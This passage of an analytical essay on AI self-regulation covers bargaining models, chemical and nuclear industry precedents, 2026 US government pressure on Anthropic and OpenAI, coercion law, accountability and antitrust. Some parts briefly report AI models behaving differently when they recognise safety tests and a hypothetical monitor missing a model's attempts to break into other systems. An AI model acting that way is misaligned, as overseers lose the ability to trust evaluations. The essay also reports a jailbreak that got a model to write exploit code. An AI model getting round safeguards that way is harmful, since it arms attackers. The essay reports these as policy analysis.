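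The government also has to prefer the agreement to waiting. Suppose complying with the law would cost the developer 100, but it could protect the public equally well for 50 because it knows its own systems. If legislation had a 60% chance of passing, the developer would agree to spend the full 50, and the public would be certain of full protection instead of having a 60% chance of it. If the chance were 20%, the developer would spend only 20, which would provide two-fifths of full protection if protection grows in proportion to spending. Officials might still accept, because the alternative is an 80% chance of no protection. A weak threat can therefore produce an agreement that both parties prefer to waiting but that achieves little.

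A government may also be able to punish one company without a new law, for instance by cancelling its contracts. If the chance of such punishment is *r* and it would cost the company *s*, the company will accept a burden up to *p* · *m* + *r* · *s*.

| Invented situation | Calculation | Largest burden the company accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A law is unlikely | 0.2 × 100 | 20 |
| A law is likely | 0.6 × 100 | 60 |
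| A law is likely, and there is a 30% chance of a sanction costing 50 | 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 | 75 |
| A law is unlikely, but there is a 50% chance of a sanction costing 200 | 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 | 120 |

In the last row, the company voluntarily accepts a greater burden than the law would have imposed. An executive branch that can make a strong enough threat could obtain concessions that the legislature would never have enacted.

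All of this assumes that the agreement averts the law and the sanction. If agreeing only lowers the chance of a law from 60% to 40%, and the law would cost the company 100, the company will pay at most (0.6 − 0.4) × 100, or 20, for the agreement. It might pay somewhat more if the voluntary work would also help it comply with the law. Likewise, if a company is as likely to face a sanction after cooperating as before, the threat gives it no reason to cooperate.

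With several companies, each would prefer the others to do the work. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry threatened with an emissions tax and finds that a sub-group of firms still has reason to take part. Suppose each of five developers expects to lose 60 from a likely law, and that voluntary work costing 150 in total would avert it. Three of them can share the work at 50 each and come out ahead, even though the other two pay nothing. None of the three can safely leave, because the remaining two would have to pay 75 each and would give up. A sanction against a single company avoids this free-riding, since nobody else can avert it for that company.

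The threat can also change. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) presents a model in which the political process affects both the strictness of the threatened rule and its probability. A company may find it cheaper to reduce *p* by lobbying than to accept *v*.

### Chemical plants without sanctions

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry feared that strict laws would follow, and at the end of the decade its trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental practices that every member had to adopt. Companies largely assessed themselves. In the early years the association sent no outside auditors and did not punish members that fell behind.

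Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000). Federal law required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox could follow more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and sector. Emissions fell across the industry, but members did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest that they improved more slowly. Companies with high emissions for their sector were also more likely to be members.

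Unlike studies of AI commitments, this study has a comparison group. The programme may also have helped non-members, perhaps by spreading good practice, in which case the comparison would miss part of the benefit. But a later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) corrected more fully for differences between members and non-members, and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

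Responsible Care suggests that fear of legislation can be enough to make companies start a programme but not to make them carry it out. A threat against the whole industry gives each member a reason to look cooperative. To change what happens inside a plant, somebody has to find out which members are failing and penalise them.

### Nuclear plants with a regulator behind them

American nuclear operators created a more demanding body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. It sends experienced teams, including staff from other companies, to watch how a plant runs, write a confidential report and grade the plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how the institute told a gathering of the industry's chief executives, few of whom wanted to come last in front of their peers, which plants had done well and which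 had done badly.

Rees concluded from interviews and documents that the institute had greatly improved how companies ran their plants. He also found that peer pressure had limits. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner bluntly that its management was to blame, and the company's top executives soon left.

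At Peach Bottom, the commission's power made the industry's own criticism harder to ignore, as the theory of the shadow of hierarchy would predict. The evidence is still weaker than it seems because every American nuclear operator belonged to the institute, so there were no nonmembers for comparison. The commission was also tightening its rules after Three Mile Island, which could explain part of the improvement.

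The chemical and nuclear industries differed in more than the presence of a regulator. Nuclear operators believed that another bad accident anywhere could close all their plants, and most sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by helping one another. AI developers may also fear that one company's disaster will bring strict laws for all, but they compete for the same customers. In 2026 they also had no regulator that could suspend an operating licence, so the US government had to use other powers.

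### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It did not let the government use them for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic drop both exceptions and permit "all lawful use", but Anthropic refused.

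On 27 February 2026, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that the company's products posed a significant supply chain risk. His department ordered its offices to remove the products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that one of the statutes covered sabotage or subversion by an adversary and did not apply to a supplier that enforced its contract terms in good faith. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated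 against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. That statute refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now treat any contractor as a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials dislike.

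One designation therefore remains in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

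In this dispute, the government wanted fewer restrictions on an AI model. Pressure to cooperate pushes a company towards whatever officials want at the time, which may not be safety.

### The June order

Trump planned to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May but postponed it that day, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea. The order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the shelved draft, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

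White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. A developer with a powerful new model asks the government whether it crosses that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials.
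3. If the model is over the threshold, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of letting operators of critical infrastructure, for example, repair their systems first.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order doesn't specify how long the partners' head start should last, so the public might have to wait much longer than that.

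The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing covers only section 3, which sets up the framework. Section 5 preserves every power that existing law gives federal departments. An official could therefore truthfully tell a developer that the framework requires no permission, while another department restricts the same model under a different law.

Developers could find it hard to refuse to take part even without that risk. Skadden advised them that the order does not penalise companies for staying out, but that those that do may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early help from federal cybersecurity programmes or being chosen as trusted partners.

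### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the company received the directive barring access by foreign nationals, including its own employees. Because it could not single out foreign nationals, it shut down both models for everyone.

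The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail. The company understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the jailbreak to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

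Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much this mattered. Anthropic said that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If so, the directive left the same danger available from other models, including one from a company the Commerce Department could not give orders to. These were Anthropic's own tests, however. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, CNN) reports that the government believed the method gave Fable abilities on the level of Mythos. Officials also had a reason to worry about even a modest jailbreak, because only the safeguards kept the public from using the underlying model's stronger abilities.

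The company spent the next two weeks working with officials and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain US organisations use Mythos again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's efforts had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026).

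The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic publicly offered more, including earlier government access to models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for government research.

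Unlike the promises in the 2026 Accord, these undertakings have a sanction behind them, but they are imprecise. *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (Outlook Business, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic must "work diligently" with the government on protocols, standards and releases. The company may find it hard to know in advance whether it has been diligent enough.

### OpenAI's limited release

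While Anthropic's models were still under restriction, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

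OpenAI agreed and on 26 June released the model to about 20 partners. How much control the government had over the list is unclear. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each customer, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed closer to the Axios version when he complained about "the government picking the customers". According to Fortune (2026), the company presented its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It nevertheless objected to making such a process the long-term default.

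CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, carried out further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release the model to everyone two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted." A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Only Anthropic's model had been under an order, so the two models had different legal positions. But a developer planning its next launch would still have good reason to ask for approval, even if officials say that none is required.

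Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the administration finished the framework for testing models' hacking abilities by its 1 August deadline, and that officials began to discuss next steps. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore dealt with the government over a dangerous model before the voluntary procedure for doing so was complete.

### How well the theory fits the American case

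The threat of a federal law was weak in June 2026. Trump had just postponed an order because it might slow the industry, and the administration had dropped mandatory reviews. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had a bill that would require government evaluation of advanced models, but Congress had not passed it. The threat of legislation alone gave developers little reason to give up sales.

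The threat of executive action against one company was much more credible. The administration had already used a procurement statute against Anthropic in March, and the June directive showed that it would take a popular product away from users with a few hours' notice. In the bargaining model, *p* · *m* was small and *r* · *s* was large. The threat in Washington came mostly from officials who could act within hours, rather than from the slow, public legislature that theories of self-regulation usually assume.

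OpenAI agreed about two weeks after the directive, as the theory predicts. This does not prove the theory, because the company had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, so the talks began before the directive. OpenAI may also have thought a short delay was reasonable or would please its government customers. Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea". OpenAI's internal discussion of the request would be better evidence, especially if executives compared the consequences of a delay with those of an order like the one Anthropic received.

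The sanctions were not very predictable. Before its launch, Anthropic had no published standard for judging whether a jailbreak of this size would lead the government to intervene. In its redeployment statement, the company proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a weapon, and how easy they are to discover. It started work on the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A shared scale could also let officials warn companies which scores would bring a response.

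When the threat of compulsion is unpredictable, a nervous company may do far more than officials would have asked for. Some of that extra caution will protect the public, and some will be wasteful, such as blocking harmless work by programmers. But if the threat seems random, a company may decide that cooperating cannot reduce the risk and spend its money on lawyers and lobbyists instead.

Cooperation may not avert the threat either. Anthropic had worked with US officials on the approach behind the June order and had let them, Britain's AISI and several private groups attack Fable's safeguards before launch. The Commerce Department imposed the controls anyway. OpenAI held a month of previews but still received a request to limit its launch. Cooperation after the government had acted seems to have worked better, since both companies could release their models widely within three weeks. A developer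 might conclude that working with officials shortens an interruption but does not prevent one. The early work may still have helped, if officials who already knew Anthropic's safeguards could judge the new classifier faster.

Part of the difficulty is that companies were dealing with several government organisations. Anthropic's good relations with testers at the Commerce Department did not protect it from the Pentagon. The officials who accept a company's promise also cannot bind Congress or the states, and California and New York have passed their own laws. In the bargaining model, *q*, the chance of a law despite an agreement, therefore stays high. The signatories of the Accord acknowledged this possibility when they wrote that their steps might in time become law.

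With the directive, the government went from friendly testing almost straight to the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. It gave no public warning and set no deadline for repairing the safeguard. It could reply that a jailbreak may spread in hours, so a deadline would have left the model exposed while Anthropic worked. That is a serious argument for an emergency power, but it would be stronger if officials had explained the danger in their letter. After the directive, they largely followed the pyramid's advice, relaxing the restrictions in stages as Anthropic cooperated and keeping the power to restore them.

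The Pentagon designation fits the pyramid less well. The appeals court accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. Anthropic had broken no rule and could have ended the dispute only by giving up the two limits it cared about most, so the sanction was more a way to win a contract negotiation than a response to misconduct.

The extent to which these threats were lawful is unsettled. Two courts disagreed about similar designations, though under differently worded statutes. No court appears to have ruled on the export directive, which the department withdrew after 18 days. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the export control statute from the usual procedures for challenging federal agencies in court. A company can lose weeks of sales before it learns whether an order was valid, so even a legally doubtful threat can be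 effective. Anthropic has argued for a statutory power to block unsafe models, with a transparent and fair procedure. This would probably increase the government's authority over developers but make its threats easier to foresee and contest.

### Where persuasion becomes coercion

American officials may urge companies to do things they cannot order them to do, but the Supreme Court has limited this where free speech is at stake.

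In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for the young. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. But in its notices it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and a police officer then visited to ask what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship, since people do not lightly ignore an official's "thinly veiled threats".

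*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York. According to the association, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing their unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the association's lawsuit to proceed, holding that Vullo was free to criticise the association and enforce insurance law, but could not use her power over insurers to punish or suppress the association's views. To decide whether an official's words were coercive, courts consider her wording and tone, whether she has regulatory authority, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences for refusing.

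By these tests, the request to OpenAI looks mostly like persuasion. No published account mentions a threat, and OpenAI described its agreement as voluntary. The offices that made the request had no obvious power to stop a launch, but this helps the government's case less than it seems to. The Rhode Island commission had no such power either, and the Commerce Department had just shown what another part of the government could do. The case for coercion would be much stronger if an official had told OpenAI to limit the launch or expect a letter like Anthropic's.

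*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, so coercion alone would not make the request unconstitutional under either case. Courts have not settled how far releasing an AI model counts as speech, and the government asked for the delay because the model might help hackers, not because of an opinion. The Pentagon case is closer to *Vullo*. The California court found that officials had punished Anthropic for its public statements. The appeals court in Washington saw only a contract dispute, noting that the department had kept working with the company through its years of advocacy for AI safety.

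The shadow of hierarchy is therefore not unlawful in itself. Legislators may warn an industry that they will pass a law, and an agency may generally warn a company that it will use a power for its proper purpose. Problems arise when officials use a power granted for one purpose to obtain something else, especially silence.

Companies that give in to official pressure seldom sue officials they still have to deal with. In *Bantam Books* the publishers sued rather than the distributor, and in *Vullo* the gun association sued rather than the insurers. After OpenAI's limited launch, the most obvious plaintiffs would have been the customers left off the list. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case about official pressure on social media companies, the plaintiffs lost because they could not show that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own judgement, had probably caused their injury. OpenAI's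 customers would have had to show the same about a company that said it had agreed voluntarily.

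## Accountability, industry influence and antitrust

The customers whom OpenAI left out of its limited launch in June 2026 had no obvious way to make the company or the White House explain the decision, so neither was accountable to them. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in 2007 as a relation between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A head teacher is accountable to her school's governors if they see the exam results, can ask why they fell and can dismiss her. If they only get a newsletter, she is being open with them without being accountable to them.

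A decision is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept the decision-maker's right to make it. Fritz Scharpf distinguished legitimacy that comes from people having a say in a decision from legitimacy that comes from the decision serving them well. Voters had no say in Anthropic's danger thresholds. The thresholds could still gain some legitimacy if they prevented accidents, but outsiders would need a way to check whether they had.

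### Following one promise out of the company

The signatories of the White House Accord promised to hire external auditors. An auditor might find that a developer's monitor misses most of a model's attempts to break into other systems, and the developer might launch the model anyway.

| Possible forum | Would it learn of the fault? | Could it demand an explanation? | Could it impose a consequence? |
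|---|---|---|---|
| The company's board | Yes, from the auditor | Yes | Yes, it could dismiss executives |
| White House officials | Only if the company told them | They could ask | Not under the Accord |
| Customers | Probably not | Only large ones | They could leave |
| A court | Perhaps, after an accident | Yes, once somebody sued | Yes |
| A congressional committee | Only if it knew to ask | Yes, by subpoena | Mostly bad publicity |

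The Accord does not require the auditor's findings to go beyond the company's board, so accountability ends inside the company. A court or a committee could make good use of the report, but someone would first have to tell them it was worth requesting. The directors can act on it, but they owe their legal duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, who may be better off if the launch goes ahead.

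Congress may fix part of this problem. Lau and colleagues report that the incoming Democratic majorities have signalled they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Congress can embarrass a company at a hearing but cannot fine it there, so any penalty would have to come from a later law or an agency.

### Six tests from political theory

Accountability is one of six standards that Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, an April paper, applies to existing ways of governing AI. Rost chose six cases: risk scores in American criminal sentencing, the regulation of AI medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU's AI Act, nuclear inspections as a model for AI, UK AISI, and frontier developers' voluntary commitments. Each case faced the same six questions and received one of four ratings on each, from strong to failing, with written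 indicators for every level. Half of the 36 ratings concern these three cases:

| Standard | Question, in brief | Developers' commitments | UK AISI | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do those affected get public reasons that they could reasonably accept? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability | Can an independent forum get information, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Failing | Adequate | Strong |
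| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or stop the AI system? | Strained | Failing | Strong |
| Non-domination | Can affected people effectively contest decisions? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the right level, from local to international? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience | Does the arrangement keep working when part of it fails? | Failing | Strained | Strained |

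The commitments did worst of the six cases. Rost attributes this mainly to developers writing the standards, running the tests and interpreting the results themselves, which leaves no outside overseer who could use further disclosure. Openness may also achieve less with the most capable models. Rost cites research in which models recognised safety tests with an accuracy approaching 80%, and argues that a model that behaves differently when tested can mislead even an evaluator with full access to it.

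The result follows partly from the definitions. An arrangement fails on legitimacy if private actors make the decisions and it exercises something like governmental authority without democratic authorisation. Almost any self-regulation by a powerful industry would fail that test, so the rating does not help in judging whether AI developers govern themselves better or worse than, for example, chemical companies did.

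The corrigibility ratings are also hard to reconcile. Rost rates developers' commitments above UK AISI because developers can correct their own models. But UK AISI tests those same models, and their developers can correct them whether or not the institute is involved. Rost concedes that another analyst might have rated the commitments as failing on corrigibility too.

Rost wrote that no institution could compel a frontier developer to withdraw a model, but about two months later the Commerce Department in effect forced Anthropic to do so. The department used export control law, so this did not strengthen the voluntary commitments, but the case shows the risk of judging them without considering the state's powers.

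Rost, who heads an institute that studies the governance of advanced AI, made all the ratings alone and offers the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to check. The paper suggests that governance comes under more strain as AI systems become more capable than their overseers. The sample hardly supports this if the voluntary commitments are excluded, and Rost acknowledges that weak institutions could explain the pattern equally well. The low rating for accountability seems the most reliable. Embedded evaluators have since given outsiders somewhat more information, but they cannot impose consequences.

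### Capture and ordinary expertise

Officials who regulate a technical industry have to learn from it. If officials writing safety rules for lifts ask manufacturers how fast the cables wear out, and check the answer against accident records, they are relying on the industry's expertise, and the rule may be a good one even if it pleases the manufacturers. But if the manufacturers also persuade officials to let only the company that built a lift service it, when independent mechanics would do the work just as safely, building owners pay more for no gain in safety.

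Only the servicing rule looks like regulatory capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), use the term for regulation that an industry repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Under this definition, a critic has to show what the public interest required, that the rules departed from it, and that the industry caused the departure. Private meetings, shared staff and industry drafts are reasons to investigate, but they do not prove capture.

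The usual charge against frontier developers is that the leading companies write the rules, the rules match what those companies already do, and their rivals would bear the cost if the rules became law. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) makes a version of this charge, saying that the largest developers are presenting themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules.

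The companies write many of the rules. Their frameworks became the basis of state laws, and the signatories of the Accord meet to set their own standards. But independent experts drafted the EU's code, and the main House bill on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Industry can also influence who writes the laws. In 2025, executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into a pro-AI super PAC, a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*.

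There is better evidence that the rules match existing practice. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Representative Sam Liccardo said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Such overlaps are common in regulation. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called them alliances of bootleggers and Baptists, since both groups gained from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, though the bootleggers' profits were not evidence that the Baptists were wrong to support those laws.

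Whether a law burdens smaller rivals more than large developers depends on which companies it covers. Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, an invented figure. A company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while one with $100 million would spend 20%, which could ruin it. But Anthropic's proposed bill would exempt the smaller company unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company with $600 million in revenue would be covered and would spend 3.3%, so the burden would fall hardest on developers just above the bill's revenue threshold.

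Even if all three premises are true, the rules might still be the ones the public needs. Establishing capture also requires showing that legislators would otherwise have adopted something better.

### What the companies asked for

In September 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI welcomed "a federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements for frontier AI", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Anthropic had proposed its own bill in June. Companies would ask for binding rules whether they wanted to burden their rivals or feared their own products, so the details of their requests are better evidence of their motives than the fact that they asked.

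The capture argument is most plausible for pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws. OpenAI asked for pre-emption in its blueprint. A single rule is cheaper to follow than several, but pre-emption also takes power from the legislatures that have been quickest to act. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, as Saxena explains. Trahan has since been reworking the Act so that it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Lau and colleagues. A developer that mainly wants consistent rules may dislike this version, but it has little reason to resist strict federal standards. The charge of capture is much more convincing against a developer that supports a federal law only when it cancels stricter state rules.

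Anthropic's request for a power to block unsafe models is evidence against simple industry capture, because officials could use that power against Anthropic. The company may still have acted out of self-interest, if it calculated that a fair procedure would be better than another surprise export order.

Support for liability rules would be another good test of developers. Senator Josh Hawley has proposed making companies pay for harm done by AI agents they design recklessly. He rejected letting executives write the regulations, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. A developer cannot satisfy a liability rule by publishing a document, so its support for one would be hard to dismiss as an attempt to turn current practice into law.

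### Do voluntary schemes delay laws or prepare them?

Critics fear that a promise like the Accord lets legislators feel the problem has been dealt with. Defenders answer that companies and officials learn from such schemes what a workable law would contain. On 29 September 2026, the day of the signing, a Republican objection blocked a safety-review bill in the Senate (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*), which seems at first to support the critics. Three Democrats had introduced the bill as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*).

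However, federal legislation was already in trouble before the Accord:

- By 11 September senators negotiating a separate, bipartisan bill had begun to disagree about how far it should go, as Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported.
- On 14 September Trump said that existing powers over technology companies were adequate. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) took this to suggest that he would not sign a bill with new rules.
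- On 16 September Senator Rand Paul stopped a bill by a fellow Republican, John Kennedy, that would have required a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Kennedy had asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can prevent (News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).
- Early on 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the negotiations had stalled.

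The Accord cannot have caused events that preceded it, and an objection from one party shows little about what most senators would have done without it. The Accord also did not end demand for a law. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's 7 October proposal for federal safety standards, continuous testing and independent audits before release. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidates.

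There is also little sign yet that the Accord has shaped legislation. The companies promised to hire auditors two months after the FRONTIER Act set out a requirement for independent review, so the voluntary text may have borrowed from the bill. Congress could still learn from the audits what access an auditor needs and what the work costs, but only if the companies share that information.

Britain offers better evidence for the critics. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements with the government legally binding, so the voluntary scheme was explicitly a preparation for law. But the bill had not passed by early 2026, as Rost notes, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed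 no frontier AI bill, so the agreements remain voluntary.

The voluntary agreements were probably not the main cause of the delay. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. But the agreements made postponement easier to defend, since ministers could point to an institute that was already testing models. Voluntary schemes seem to make delay more comfortable for governments that have other reasons to wait, but they also give governments that want to legislate a template. An expiry date would help with delay, because companies and ministers would have to renew an arrangement in public or admit that it had ended.

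### Who depends on whom

A government that is reluctant to legislate may also need something from the companies. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, object to the common picture of states and AI companies as rivals in which one side gains whatever power the other loses. They define power as the ability of a state or company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does, and they list political, economic and technical ways in which each can strengthen or weaken the other. American cases from 2025 and 2026 fit each of their four categories:

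- The state strengthened a company when the Commerce Department let Nvidia, the chipmaker, sell advanced chips to approved Chinese customers.
- The state weakened a company when the department restricted Anthropic's models.
- A company strengthened the state when Anthropic put its models on classified government networks.
- A company weakened the state when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use those models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

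The last case shows that Singh and Reuel's categories are not moral judgements, since many people would welcome a company's refusal to help a government watch its citizens. They can also overlap. When Anthropic offered officials computing power and staff after the June order, it strengthened the state while trying to recover its freedom to sell. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they focus on great powers and that it is often unclear whether a company means to undermine a state. Their scheme is a useful list of what to look for, but it does not predict who will prevail.

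In 1962 the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that a party has power over those who depend on it, and that they depend on it more when they value what it supplies and less when they can get it elsewhere. The Pentagon relied on Anthropic's models enough to allow 180 days for removing them, but it could turn to other American developers, whereas Anthropic could get permission to export from the United States only from the US government. A single developer is therefore in a weak position against the government, but the industry as a whole is in a strong one because the government has nowhere else to find comparable models, engineers and knowledge.

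Developers also need electricity. Singh and Reuel cite a forecast that the world's data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double the earlier level, and suggest that a state could threaten to cut companies off from the grid. This threat is harder to make in the United States than in China, as private companies own most of the American electricity supply. American officials have more influence through permits for power plants and grid connections.

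Nvidia's case in November 2026 shows that a company and a government can depend on each other. Nvidia's business in China depended on export licences. But when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during a scandal with national security implications, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors to take him back. The directors reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, Lau and colleagues report. Nvidia is a signatory of the Accord, which relies on a committee of independent directors as its final check. Directors who yield to a president on who runs the company may also yield if he wants them to overlook a bad audit.

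### Why safety agreements between rivals are risky

Developers would be much harder to pressure if they acted together. If they had all agreed to refuse the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon would have had no comparable American supplier. Antitrust law exists partly to stop suppliers from combining against their customers in this way. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win under it can recover three times their losses.

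A company's antitrust risk depends on what it agrees to with its rivals. Developers that share a warning about a jailbreak are unlikely to harm competition. Agreeing on a common safety test is usually defensible too, but rivals can misuse one. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic pipes out of a fire safety code, and the Supreme Court let a verdict against one of them stand. An agreement to improve models more slowly is the riskiest of the three, because model quality is one of the main things developers compete on.

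A sincere concern for safety may not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. An engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and the society could not argue that competition was harmful. Rivals can also use cooperation as an excuse for doing less. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting the allegation.

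### The slowdown lawsuit

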